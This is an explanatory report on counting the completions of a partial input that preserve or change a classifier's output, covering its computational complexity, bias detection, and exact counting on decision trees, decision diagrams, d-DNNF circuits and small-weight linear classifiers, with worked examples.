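# Counting the completions that preserve or change a classifier's output

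## What does it mean to count the completions of a partial input?

A classifier is a program that takes the description of a case and outputs one of a few labels, such as "accept" or "reject". Most classifiers today are produced by machine learning, so nobody wrote down the rules they follow, and people affected by their decisions may want a reason. Counting completions is one way to provide one. We fix some facts in the description, let the others take every possible combination of values, and count how many of these completions get the same label as the original case. If nearly all of them do, the fixed facts explain much of the decision, but if few do, the decision depends heavily on the other facts.

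*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a journal that gets so many submissions that it uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject them. When the system rejects a paper and its author demands an explanation, the editor could answer that the journal accepts only 1 in 20 of the papers that cite nothing from the journal, so the author should add some references to it next time. The editor has fixed one feature of the paper, ignored the rest, and quoted a proportion.

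The editor in the same story could also answer without using proportions. One answer would name changes that would have got the paper accepted. Another would name features (over ten pages, in a font smaller than 11 points) that guarantee rejection whatever else is in the paper. A proportion is weaker than the second answer, but it exists for every choice of features, including the many that do not determine the decision on their own.

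### Definitions

Barceló and colleagues consider classifiers whose features and labels are all 0 or 1. An *instance* is a full input, a row of n zeros and ones, and a classifier f assigns 0 or 1 to each instance. A *partial instance* has the symbol ⊥ in some positions, which marks those features as open. A *completion* of a partial instance is an instance made by replacing each ⊥ with a 0 or a 1. Each open feature doubles the number of completions, so a partial instance with k open features has 2^k of them.

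Let x be the instance whose prediction is being explained, and let y be a partial instance that keeps some of x's values and leaves the rest unspecified. Three quantities follow.

```
preserving count = number of completions z of y with f(z) = f(x)
changing count   = number of completions z of y with f(z) ≠ f(x)
                 = 2^k − preserving count
preserving share = preserving count / 2^k
```

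The preserving count is always at least 1, because x is a completion of y. If the changing count is 0, the fixed features form a sufficient reason for the prediction. If it is above 0, the open features form a contrastive reason, meaning that changing only these features can change the prediction.

The preserving share is also the probability that an instance keeps the prediction when each open feature is set by an independent fair coin toss. The journal example does not mention this assumption, which gives every combination of open features the same weight, including combinations that no author would produce. An editor who took "1 in 20" from the journal's records would instead be counting papers that people submitted, in which length, topic and references are related.

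### A worked example with five features

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example whose completions can be counted by hand. Its linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. The weights are (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and the threshold is 5. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has the sum 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the prediction is 1.

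Fixing feature 1 at its value, 1, and leaving the other four open gives the partial instance (1, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥), which has 2^4 = 16 completions. The table lists them all, with feature 3 equal to 0 on the left and 1 on the right.

| Completion | Sum | Prediction | Completion | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
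| (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 7 | 1 | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 6 | 1 | (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 8 | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 7 | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 |

Eight completions keep the prediction 1 (the preserving count) and eight change it (the changing count), so the preserving share is 1/2. Seven of the eight preserving completions have feature 3 at 0, as the original input does.

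A share of 1/2 is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the natural one is the share with no features fixed. All five features are then open, so there are 32 completions. Sixteen of them are the ones in the table. The other sixteen have feature 1 at 0, and none of those can reach the threshold, because the only other positive weights are 1 and 2 and the sum is therefore at most 3. The preserving count stays at 8, now out of 32, so fixing feature 1 doubles the share from 1/4 to 1/2.

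### Positive completions and preserving completions

The underlying computational problem is known in the literature as CountCompletions. In the original definition by Barceló and colleagues, the input is a classifier and a partial instance, and the output is the number of completions that the classifier labels 1. These are the *positive* completions, and P denotes their number. The definition does not involve the instance x or its prediction, so getting the preserving count from P takes one small step.

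- If f(x) = 1, the preserving count is P and the changing count is 2^k − P.
- If f(x) = 0, the preserving count is 2^k − P and the changing count is P.

The input (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) shows the second case. It differs from the earlier input only in feature 1, its sum is 1, and its prediction is 0. With nothing fixed, P is still 8, because P does not depend on the input. The preserving count is therefore 32 − 8 = 24, and the share is 3/4. The journal's author is in the same position, since acceptance is label 1 and the paper got label 0. An acceptance rate of 1 in 20 therefore gives a preserving share of 19/20, which means that papers without a citation to the journal are rejected 95% of the time.

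Some later papers define the query directly as the share. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, divide the preserving count by the number of completions and call the result the completion count. For exact computation the choice makes no difference, since multiplying the share by 2^k gives the preserving count. But the share also works for features that take real values, which Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) include in *Additive Models Explained*. The number of completions is then infinite, so only a proportion makes sense.

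The 2024 paper adds a *global* version, which describes the whole classifier instead of one decision. It keeps the same set of fixed features and averages the preserving share over every possible input x. In the five-feature classifier with feature 1 fixed, the share is 1/2 for each of the 16 inputs where feature 1 is 1, because their completions split evenly between the two labels, and 1 for each of the 16 inputs where feature 1 is 0. The global share is therefore 3/4. The discussion below is about the local version unless it mentions the global one.

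Inputs other than completions can also be worth counting. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) gives the example of counting the inputs that differ from the actual one in at most five features and receive a different output. Any features can be among those five, whereas CountCompletions keeps the fixed features unchanged and lets all the open ones change at once.

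### Why listing the completions fails

The table above took 16 evaluations of the classifier. The same method works for 20 open features, which have about a million completions that a laptop can check quickly. A hundred yes/no features is not many for a trained model, but if all of them are open, there are 2^100 completions, roughly 1.27 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years, close to 3,000 times the age of the universe. A million such computers would still need 40 million years, and ten more open features would multiply that time by 1,024.

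This rules out listing the completions but doesn't yet rule out counting them, because a count can have a shortcut. For example, if a linear classifier has 100 features whose weights all equal 1, its sum depends only on how many features equal 1, so binomial coefficients give the number of positive completions after a hundred or so additions. Computational complexity theory studies whether such a shortcut exists for a whole family of classifiers, whatever their weights, and this report uses its vocabulary from here on.

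### The complexity classes

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. The length counts every digit of the input, including the digits of a linear classifier's weights. Complexity theorists treat polynomial-time algorithms as feasible and slower ones as infeasible. This standard is crude, since an algorithm that takes n^50 steps on an input of length n runs in polynomial time but is useless in practice. Listing all 2^k completions is infeasible by this standard because 2^k outgrows every fixed power of k.

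The best-known classes contain yes/no questions. A question belongs to *NP* if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does some completion of y change the prediction?" is in NP because the certificate is a completion that changes it, which can be checked by running the classifier once. *coNP* is defined the same way, but with certificates for "no". "Does every completion of y keep the prediction?" is in coNP because a single completion that changes the prediction proves that the answer is no. Nearly everyone in the field believes that NP contains questions without a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. This assumption is written P ≠ NP, and hardness results in this area rely on it or on similar assumptions.

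*#P*, pronounced "sharp P", is the counting version of NP. It contains functions that count how many certificates exist, rather than decide whether one exists. Valiant (1979) introduced it in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 19*, notes for a university course on complexity theory, defines it as follows. A function f is in #P if there is a polynomial-time checking program M such that f(x) is the number of strings u, of a length polynomial in the length of x, for which M accepts the pair (x, u). CountCompletions meets this definition as long as the classifier runs in polynomial time, which linear classifiers, decision trees and neural networks all do. Here x is the classifier together with the partial instance, and u is a row of values for the open features. M fills in those values, runs the classifier and accepts if the output is 1.

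Valiant observed that for many combinatorial problems it is easy to detect whether a solution exists, yet nobody knows an efficient way to count the solutions (quoted in Arora and Barak, *Complexity of counting*). One can argue that a count is hard by using a *reduction*, a polynomial-time method for solving one problem with the help of a solver for another. If A reduces to B, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

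Bun describes two kinds of reduction between counting problems. A *parsimonious* reduction from a problem A to a problem B translates each input of A into an input of B with the same count. An *oracle* reduction is looser because it may make repeated calls to an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any instance of B in a single step, and do arithmetic with the answers.

Bun's example of an oracle reduction needs only one call. A formula that is a list of alternatives, such as (p and not q) or (q and r), is easy to make true by satisfying any alternative that does not contradict itself. A formula can also be a list of requirements, such as (p or q) and (not p or r). Finding an assignment that meets all the requirements is the classic hard problem of NP, and counting such assignments is correspondingly hard. But the negation of a list of requirements is a list of alternatives, so an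 oracle that counts solutions for lists of alternatives can count the assignments that satisfy the negation. If there are m of these and the formula has n variables, the list of requirements has 2^n − m solutions. Counting solutions is therefore just as hard for lists of alternatives as for lists of requirements. The same subtraction turns the number of positive completions into the number of preserving completions.

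A parsimonious reduction could not do this unless P = NP. It would have to turn requirements that cannot all be met together into a list of alternatives with zero solutions. Such a list is easy to recognise, so the reduction would let us decide in polynomial time whether requirements can be met together, which is an NP-hard problem.

A function is *#P-complete* if it belongs to #P and every function in #P has an oracle reduction to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one #P-complete function would yield one for every function in #P. It would also show that P = NP, because counting certificates is enough to determine whether any exist. Barceló and colleagues proved that CountCompletions is #P-complete even for linear classifiers, such as the one in the five-feature example.

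### Comparing counts with yes/no questions

Strictly, #P and NP can't be compared directly, because problems in #P have numbers as answers and problems in NP have yes/no answers. Barceló and colleagues write that #P is "harder" than certain classes of yes/no questions and add in a footnote that the comparison properly goes through another class, *PP*. A question belongs to PP if it has the form "do at least half of the candidates pass the check?", where the check runs in polynomial time. For a classifier, one such question is whether at least half of the completions get label 1.

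Bun proves that an oracle for PP is as powerful as an oracle for #P, even though it only answers yes or no. The five-feature example shows how. Suppose we don't yet know that 8 of the 16 completions in the table are positive. We add 16 dummy candidates, exactly N of which count as positive. The oracle answers yes when at least half of the 32 candidates are positive, which means the unknown count plus N is at least 16. As N rises from 0, the first yes comes at N = 8, so the count is 16 − 8 = 8. Binary search finds this value of N in at most five questions. With 100 open features, it needs at most 101 questions, while listing the completions would need about 10^30 evaluations. So if counting the positive completions exactly is hard, deciding whether a majority of completions is positive is hard too.

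The *polynomial hierarchy* extends NP to harder yes/no questions. Fortnow (2009) defines it in *A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem*. The lowest level is polynomial time, and each higher level is NP with an oracle for the level below. The question "are there ten features such that every completion that keeps them fixed also keeps the prediction?" is two levels above polynomial time, because it puts an "every" inside a "some". Higher levels allow more such alternations.

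Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time program with an oracle for #P can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. CountCompletions for linear classifiers is #P-complete, so an oracle that counts their completions exactly would also be enough. Complexity theorists believe that an oracle for NP would not be enough for the higher levels of the hierarchy.

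## What does the count say about a decision?

In the five-feature example, features 1, 3 and 4 form a sufficient reason, with a preserving share of 1. When they are fixed at the input's values (1, 0 and 1), the weighted sum is 7 plus feature 2 minus feature 5. This is at least 6, which is above the threshold of 5, so all four completions keep the prediction.

Bassan and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when the features outside it are not a contrastive reason. The example input has a sum of 6. Flipping feature 1 alone lowers the sum to 1, flipping feature 3 alone lowers it to 3, and flipping feature 4 alone lowers it to 4. All three sums are below the threshold, so each of these features is a contrastive reason by itself, and every sufficient reason must include all three. The smallest sufficient reason is features 1, 3 and 4, and the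 only others add feature 2, feature 5 or both.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use "sufficient reason" only for sets from which no feature can be removed, so they would accept only features 1, 3 and 4 here. Barceló and colleagues use the term more broadly, so that a full input is always a sufficient reason for its own prediction. Below, "minimal" refers to the narrower sense.

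### What a share below 1 adds

In the example, no pair of features is sufficient, so a yes/no test rejects all ten and gives us no way to choose between them. Subercaseaux and colleagues computed the share for each pair, and the values range from 1/8 to 7/8.

The best pair is features 1 and 3. Of its eight completions, only (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), with a sum of 4, changes the prediction. The worst pair is features 2 and 5, where only the original input keeps the prediction. Its share is 1/8, lower than the 1/4 with nothing fixed. Someone who knows only that feature 2 is 0 and feature 5 is 1 should therefore be less confident that the output is 1 than someone who knows nothing about the input.

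We can't tell from a share of 7/8 which completion is the exception. If that completion is common in practice, the explanation will fail more than one time in eight.

### How common a change is, and how near

Barceló and colleagues turn the journal editor's answer about changes that would have got the paper accepted into a yes/no problem, *minimum change required*. Given a classifier, an instance x and a number k, the problem is to decide whether some instance differs from x in at most k features and gets a different prediction. The smallest k for which the answer is "yes" is the distance from x to the nearest instance with a different prediction.

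For a linear classifier, this distance is easy to find. Subercaseaux and colleagues give each feature a score. For an input with prediction 1, the score is how much the sum drops when the feature flips. The scores in the example are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. The sum is 1 above the threshold, so flipping any one feature with a score of 2 or more changes the prediction. If no single flip were enough, we would flip the features in decreasing order of score until the sum fell below the threshold.

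The distance is a poor guide to the count. In a linear classifier with 100 binary features, all with weight 1, and a threshold of 1, an input with a single 1 is one flip away from a different output, but only one of the 2^100 inputs, the one with all zeros, gets that output. If the threshold is 60, the input with all ones is 41 flips away from a different output, although about 97% of all inputs get that output.

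The two measures suit different people. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change needs the minimum change, as does someone worried about typing errors, which usually affect only one or two features. The share is for someone who has been given a few facts as the reason for a decision and wants to know how far those facts account for it.

### Fixing one more feature can lower the share

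Fixing an extra fact can raise or lower the share. If we fix feature 1 of the example input, the share rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If we instead fix feature 2 at its actual value of 0, only three of the 16 remaining completions reach the threshold: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The share then falls from 8/32 (25%) to 3/16 (just under 19%).

Feature 2 has a positive weight, so its value of 0 works against the prediction 1. The classifier outputs 1 despite this feature, as its score of −1 also indicates. A fall in the share therefore identifies a fact that counted against the decision.

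Falls like this are unavoidable. If we set feature 2 to 1 instead, 5 of the 16 completions are positive, and the original share of 1/4 is the average of 3/16 and 5/16. For any open feature, the share before fixing it is the average of the shares for its two possible values. If those two shares differ, one value raises the share and the other lowers it, and the input may have either value.

Fixing feature 2 cuts the preserving count from 8 to 3 and the changing count from 24 to 13. Neither count can grow when we fix another feature, because the new completions are a subset of the old ones. The raw counts therefore hide the feature's effect, and we should compare sets of different sizes by their shares of preserving and changing completions.

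A sufficient reason stays sufficient when we add features to it, but a δ-sufficient reason with δ below 1 may stop being δ-sufficient. Feature 1 alone reaches δ = 1/2, but features 1 and 2 together reach only 3/8. This is one reason it is hard to search for small feature sets.

### The average over all inputs never falls

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that fixing another feature never lowers the global share, though it can lower the share for a single input. For yes/no features and uniform completions, the proof takes a few lines.

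Sort all inputs into groups, so that two inputs are in the same group if they agree on the fixed features. The inputs in a group all have the same completions, namely the members of the group. Let p be the fraction of the group with label 1. An input with label 1 then has a preserving share of p, and an input with label 0 has a share of 1 − p. A fraction p of the group has the former share and a fraction 1 − p has the latter, so the average over the group is

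```
g(p) = p·p + (1 − p)·(1 − p) = p² + (1 − p)²
```

The global share is the average of g(p) over the groups, which are all the same size. Fixing one more feature splits each group into two halves. If p₁ and p₀ are the fractions of positive inputs in the halves, then p = (p₁ + p₀)/2. The function g is convex (its graph is a parabola that opens upwards), so the average of its values at p₁ and p₀ can't be below its value at the midpoint. Multiplying out gives the exact gain for the group:

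```
[g(p₁) + g(p₀)]/2 − g(p) = (p₁ − p₀)²/2
```

A square is never negative, so no group loses anything and the global share can't fall.

In the five-feature example, with nothing fixed, all inputs form one group with p = 1/4, so the global share is 1/16 + 9/16 = 0.625. Fixing feature 1 splits the inputs into a half with p₁ = 1/2 and a half with p₀ = 0. The gain is (1/2)²/2 = 0.125, which brings the global share to the 3/4 found earlier.

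Fixing feature 2 lowered the share of the example input. Across all 32 inputs, fixing feature 2 at each input's own value raises the share of 18 inputs by 1/16 and lowers the share of the other 14 by the same amount, so the average rises by 1/128. The global share can therefore increase even when the explanation gets worse for many individual decisions, and a person who asks about one decision still needs the local share.

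Global and local shares also have different ranges. With two labels, the global share g(p) is never below 1/2, so 0.625 is close to the bottom of its range. A local share can be as low as 1/2^k, where k is the number of open features.

Bassan and colleagues' proof also holds for any number of labels, real-valued features, and any probability distribution over the inputs, including distributions in which the features depend on each other. The difficulty of computing the global share is a separate question.

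### Detecting dependence on a protected feature

A *protected* feature is one that a decision should not depend on, such as gender or age. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if the classifier would decide differently about someone who differs only in protected features. To test for this with a count, we fix every unprotected feature at its actual value and leave the protected ones open. The decision is biased exactly when the changing count is above 0. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) states the same condition in terms of explanations: some contrastive reason consists only of protected features.

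This use of the count often takes little computation. With m protected yes/no features there are 2^m completions, so with one protected feature the count needs only two evaluations of the classifier, however many unprotected features there are.

Darwiche and Hirth illustrate bias with a college admissions classifier. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of four conditions: they have applied before, have high grades, have work experience, or come from a rich hometown. Suppose hometown is a protected feature. Susan passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich hometown, but she is a first-time applicant with no work experience. If we leave only her hometown open, the classifier admits her under both completions, so the decision about her is not biased.

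Her case still shows that the classifier is biased. She has two minimal sufficient reasons, the exam with her grades and the exam with her hometown. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) gives the general rule. If every minimal sufficient reason contains a protected feature, the decision is biased. If only some do, the decision is unbiased, but the classifier must make a biased decision about someone else. Here that person is a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither high grades nor work experience. The classifier admits such an applicant only if their hometown is rich.

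The count measures how widespread the bias is. The five features describe 32 possible applicants, and the classifier makes biased decisions about two of them: the applicant just described and the otherwise identical one from a poorer hometown. For larger classifiers, *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) shows how to write a logical formula that characterises all the biased decisions, so a program that counts a formula's solutions could count them.

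An auditor might instead fix only the protected feature and compare the acceptance rates of the two groups. The college classifier admits 8 of the 16 possible applicants from rich hometowns and 7 of the 16 others. Even if the rates were equal, its decisions could still depend on hometown. For example, a classifier that admits applicants who either passed the exam or come from a rich hometown, but not both, accepts half of each group, yet changing any applicant's hometown would reverse the decision.

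Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux, in *Foundations of Languages for Interpretability and Bias Detection*, say that a classifier without biased decisions also accepts members of different groups at equal rates. That is true if the other features are independent of the protected ones, as they are when coin tosses set them. It can be false for real applicants, whose school or postcode may be related to where they grew up. A classifier can then disadvantage a group without using the protected feature, even though the changing count is 0 for every decision. They call their concept of bias restricted and simplistic.

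Auditors can apply the same idea to recorded cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that changing the protected attributes flips 8.0% of decisions on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, but that only 0.90% of decisions are cases where the person would have advanced if not for those attributes. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the figures are 2.7% and 2.65%. A count of changed outputs includes flips in both directions, so an auditor looking for harm has to separate the rejections from the acceptances. The paper also warns against flagging decisions for being close to the threshold, since closeness doesn't show that a protected attribute affected the decision.

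### Causes and interactions

The editor's advice to add references doesn't follow from the acceptance rate of 1 in 20. The editor would at least need to know the rate for papers that do cite the journal, and even if that rate were higher, it would not show that adding references would help this paper.

In the five-feature example, the positive rate is 5/16 for inputs with feature 2 at 1 and 3/16 for inputs with feature 2 at 0. Switching feature 2 from 0 to 1 changes the output for only two of the 13 rejected inputs that have it at 0, so the higher rate doesn't show that someone with a rejected input should make the switch.

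Running the classifier on a modified input shows what the program would output, but not what effects a real change in the person would have. An applicant who gets a job will probably also have a different income, and perhaps a different address. A completion count ignores such effects because it varies the open features independently of one another and of the fixed ones.

You also can't tell from a single count which features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. For example, suppose that one classifier with features a and b outputs a, and another outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Both label the input a = 1, b = 0 as 1. The table lists the preserving share of this input for every choice of fixed features.

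| Fixed features | Output is a | Output is 1 when exactly one feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

With nothing fixed, the two classifiers have equal shares, although b is irrelevant to one and essential to the other. We need all four rows to detect the interaction between the features. We take the share with both features fixed, subtract both shares with only one fixed, and add the share with none fixed. The result is 0 for the classifier that outputs a and 1/2 for the other.

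Bassan, Huang and Katz find a similar four-term difference in the global share. If the features are independent, fixing a feature raises the global share at least as much when another feature is already fixed as when it is open, and the extra gain depends on the square of the difference. For the classifier that needs exactly one 1, fixing b leaves the global share at 1/2 if a is open, but raises it from 1/2 to 1 if a is already fixed.

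## Which classifiers can be counted exactly in polynomial time?

Exact counting is #P-complete for linear classifiers, but Barceló and colleagues show that it takes polynomial time for free binary decision diagrams, which include decision trees. The difference comes from how the models represent functions. A decision tree sorts all inputs into separate groups, one for each leaf, and the size of each group is easy to compute. A linear classifier's weights don't provide such a grouping, even when they describe the same function as a tree.

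### Counting on a decision tree

We can redraw the five-feature classifier as a tree that tests feature 1 first, then 3, then 4, and tests features 2 and 5 only where they still affect the output.

```
feature 1 = 0: output 0
feature 1 = 1:
    feature 3 = 0:
        feature 4 = 1: output 1              4 completions
        feature 4 = 0:
            feature 2 = 1: output 1          2 completions
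            feature 2 = 0:
                feature 5 = 0: output 1      1 completion
                feature 5 = 1: output 0
    feature 3 = 1:
        feature 4 = 0: output 0
        feature 4 = 1:
            feature 2 = 0: output 0
            feature 2 = 1:
                feature 5 = 0: output 1      1 completion
                feature 5 = 1: output 0
```

To count the positive completions of (1, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥), we go through the leaves with output 1 and skip any whose path contradicts a fixed value. Each remaining leaf contributes 2^u completions, where u is the number of open features that its path does not test. The first positive leaf leaves features 2 and 5 untested, so it contributes 4. The total is 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8, which matches the full list of 16 completions. Every input ends at exactly one leaf, so we count no completion twice. For a tree with L leaves and n features, this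 takes about L × n steps.

The method carries over to a vote among several trees only while the number of trees stays small.

### Counting on a decision diagram

The two tests of feature 5 in the tree have identical outcomes, so they can be merged into one node, which turns the tree into a graph with seven tests instead of eight. The saving is much larger for some other functions. A tree that checks whether the number of 1s among n features is odd must test every feature on every path, so it has 2^n leaves. A graph needs only 2n − 1 tests, because it only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

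A graph that small can still contain 2^n paths, which is too many to go through one by one. Instead, we work upwards from the outputs and compute the fraction of completions that get output 1 starting from each node.

```
output 1:                      share = 1
output 0:                      share = 0
node testing an open feature:  share = average of its two children's shares
node testing a fixed feature:  share = share of the child on the matching edge
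```

In the merged diagram with feature 1 fixed at 1, the calculation runs as follows.

| Node | Child for value 0 | Child for value 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature 5 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| feature 2, when feature 3 is 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| feature 4, when feature 3 is 0 | 3/4 | 1 | 7/8 |
| feature 2, when feature 3 is 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| feature 4, when feature 3 is 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| feature 3 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
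| feature 1 (fixed at 1) | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Half of the 16 completions is 8. The 7/8 in the third row is the share for fixing features 1 and 3, the best pair for the example input. If no features are fixed, only the last row changes. The root becomes the average of 0 and 1/2, which gives the baseline share of 1/4. Each new partial instance requires one more pass over the graph, which handles every edge once.

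### Why a repeated test breaks the count

Averaging a node's two children is correct only if the random value of the tested feature doesn't affect later tests. FBDDs guarantee this by testing each feature at most once on any path. Without that restriction, averaging can give the wrong result. For example, a diagram that checks (p or q) and then (not p or r) can test p twice on the same path.

```
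A: test p.  If 1, go to C.         If 0, go to B.
B: test q.  If 1, go to C.         If 0, output 0.
C: test p.  If 0, output 1.        If 1, go to D.
D: test r.  If 1, output 1.        If 0, output 0.
```

The averaging rule gives shares of 1/2 at D, 3/4 at C, 3/8 at B and 9/16 at A. With eight inputs, the count would be 4.5, which is impossible. The true count is 4. The error arises at C, where the rule treats p as equally likely to be 0 or 1, although the route to C has already fixed its value. Inputs that come straight from A all have p = 1, so their true share at C is 1/2, while inputs that come from B all have p = 0, so their true share is 1.

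This is easy to fix in a tree because only one path leads to each node, so we know the earlier answer and can delete the impossible branch. In this diagram, two paths with different answers meet at C, so we would need two copies of C. A larger diagram may need exponentially many copies.

No method avoids this in general unless P = NP. The construction above turns any list of requirements into a diagram with one test for each feature mentioned in each requirement, so a fast way to count on such diagrams would also quickly count the solutions of any list of requirements. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, examined eight kinds of query and found that diagrams with unrestricted repetition support none of them in polynomial time unless P = NP, not even checking whether any input gets output 1.

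### Circuits that multiply and add

FBDDs belong to a wider family of models that allow the same kind of counting. These models are circuits built from AND gates and OR gates, with negation applied only to single features. A circuit is in *deterministic decomposable negation normal form*, or *d-DNNF*, if it meets two conditions:

- The parts that feed an AND gate have no features in common (decomposability).
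- At most one of the parts that feed an OR gate can be true for any input (determinism).

The first condition makes the parts of an AND gate independent under coin tosses, so their shares multiply. The second prevents the parts of an OR gate from overlapping, so their shares add. An open feature, negated or not, has a share of 1/2, and a fixed one has a share of 0 or 1.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give a small example, a neuron with inputs A, B and C that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. If C is 0, either A or B is enough, and if C is 1, the neuron needs both. As a formula, this is

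```
(not C and (A or B))  or  (C and A and B)
```

The inner "A or B" violates determinism because A and B can both be 1. Adding their shares would give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, although A and B are both 0 on a quarter of the inputs. Writing it as "A or (not A and B)" removes the overlap and gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The share for the whole formula is then 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2, so 4 of the 8 inputs are positive.

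A decision diagram node that tests feature X is a small circuit of this type: (X and one child) or (not X and the other child). The two cases exclude each other because X is true in one and false in the other. The AND gates are decomposable if neither child tests X again, which is the FBDD condition. The averaging rule is therefore a special case of multiplying and adding.

Counting with whole numbers instead of shares requires a third condition, *smoothness*, which means that all parts of an OR gate mention the same features. Otherwise the count for a part that omits a feature would be too low. Darwiche and Marquis point out that any d-DNNF circuit can be made smooth in polynomial time, so this condition doesn't rule out any of them.

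### The knowledge compilation map

Darwiche and Marquis compare more than a dozen ways of writing down a function with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. They ask how compact each form is and which questions we can answer quickly with it. The table shows the forms that matter most for counting. "No" means a polynomial-time method would imply P = NP.

| Form | Restriction | Fast counting | Fast test of whether two models agree everywhere |
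|---|---|---|---|
| list of positive inputs | writes out every positive input | yes | yes |
| ordered BDD (OBDD) | tests features in the same order on every path | yes | yes |
| FBDD | tests each feature at most once on a path | yes | unknown |
| d-DNNF | disjoint ANDs, exclusive ORs | yes | unknown |
| DNNF | disjoint ANDs only | no | no |
| BDD | none on the order or number of tests | no | no |

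From the list of positive inputs down to DNNF, each form can represent anything the form in the row above can, with at most polynomial growth in size. However, some functions have small d-DNNF circuits but no polynomial-size FBDD, and some have small FBDDs but no polynomial-size OBDD. The gap between DNNF and d-DNNF depends on the assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, which most complexity theorists accept.

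Lists of alternatives, which are easy to satisfy but hard to count, belong to the DNNF row. Each alternative is a valid AND gate, but the lists lack determinism because their alternatives may overlap.

d-DNNF is the best choice in the table if we only need to count, because it is the most compact form that allows counting in polynomial time. All the forms let us fix features in polynomial time, so we can use the same circuit for every partial instance. Nobody knew in 2002 whether d-DNNF circuits can be negated in polynomial time, but we can count the negative completions without negation by subtracting the number of positive completions from the total.

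For a fixed order of features, each function also has exactly one fully reduced OBDD, so two classifiers agree on every input exactly when their reduced diagrams are identical. *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (2026) is part of a continuing search for more general forms that keep this uniqueness. It is also quick to verify that a diagram never repeats a test, whereas *New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* (2015) notes that no efficient algorithm is known for recognising whether a DNNF circuit is deterministic.

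### Linear classifiers with small integer weights

If a linear classifier's weights are small whole numbers, we can count the completions with a simple table. The same table is used for the knapsack problem, in which we have items of various sizes and want to know which selections fit into a bag.

When feature 1 of the five-feature classifier is fixed at 1, the completion with the highest sum sets features 2 and 4 to 1 and features 3 and 5 to 0. Its sum is 8, which is 3 above the threshold of 5. Changing any of these four values lowers the sum by the size of that feature's weight: 1 for feature 2, 3 for feature 3, 2 for feature 4 and 1 for feature 5. A completion is positive as long as its changes lower the sum by at most 3 in total. Counting the positive completions therefore means counting the selections of items with sizes 1, 3, 2 and 1 that fit in a knapsack of capacity 3.

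Let N(i, c) be the number of selections from the first i items with a total size of at most c. Each selection either leaves out item i, whose size is aᵢ, or includes it and has c − aᵢ left for the others:

```
N(i, c) = N(i − 1, c) + N(i − 1, c − aᵢ)
```

The second term is 0 if the item is larger than c. With no items, only the empty selection exists, so N(0, c) = 1. We fill in the table row by row.

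| Items considered | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 (size 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| feature 3 (size 3) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| feature 4 (size 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| feature 5 (size 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The bottom right cell is the number of positive completions, 8. For a classifier with 100 features and weights of at most 1,000, the capacity never needs to be more than 100,000, since a bag of that size holds every item. Filling the table then takes about ten million additions, which a laptop does in well under a second.

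This does not contradict the #P-completeness of the problem, because the running time depends on the size of the weights, not the number of digits needed to write them. A hundred weights of 30 digits each fit on a page or two, but the table could have 10^32 columns. Adding a digit to each weight makes the description slightly longer but the table ten times wider. Algorithms like this, which are polynomial in the numbers themselves but exponential in their length, are called *pseudo-polynomial*. Counting is therefore hard only for classifiers with large, finely graded weights.

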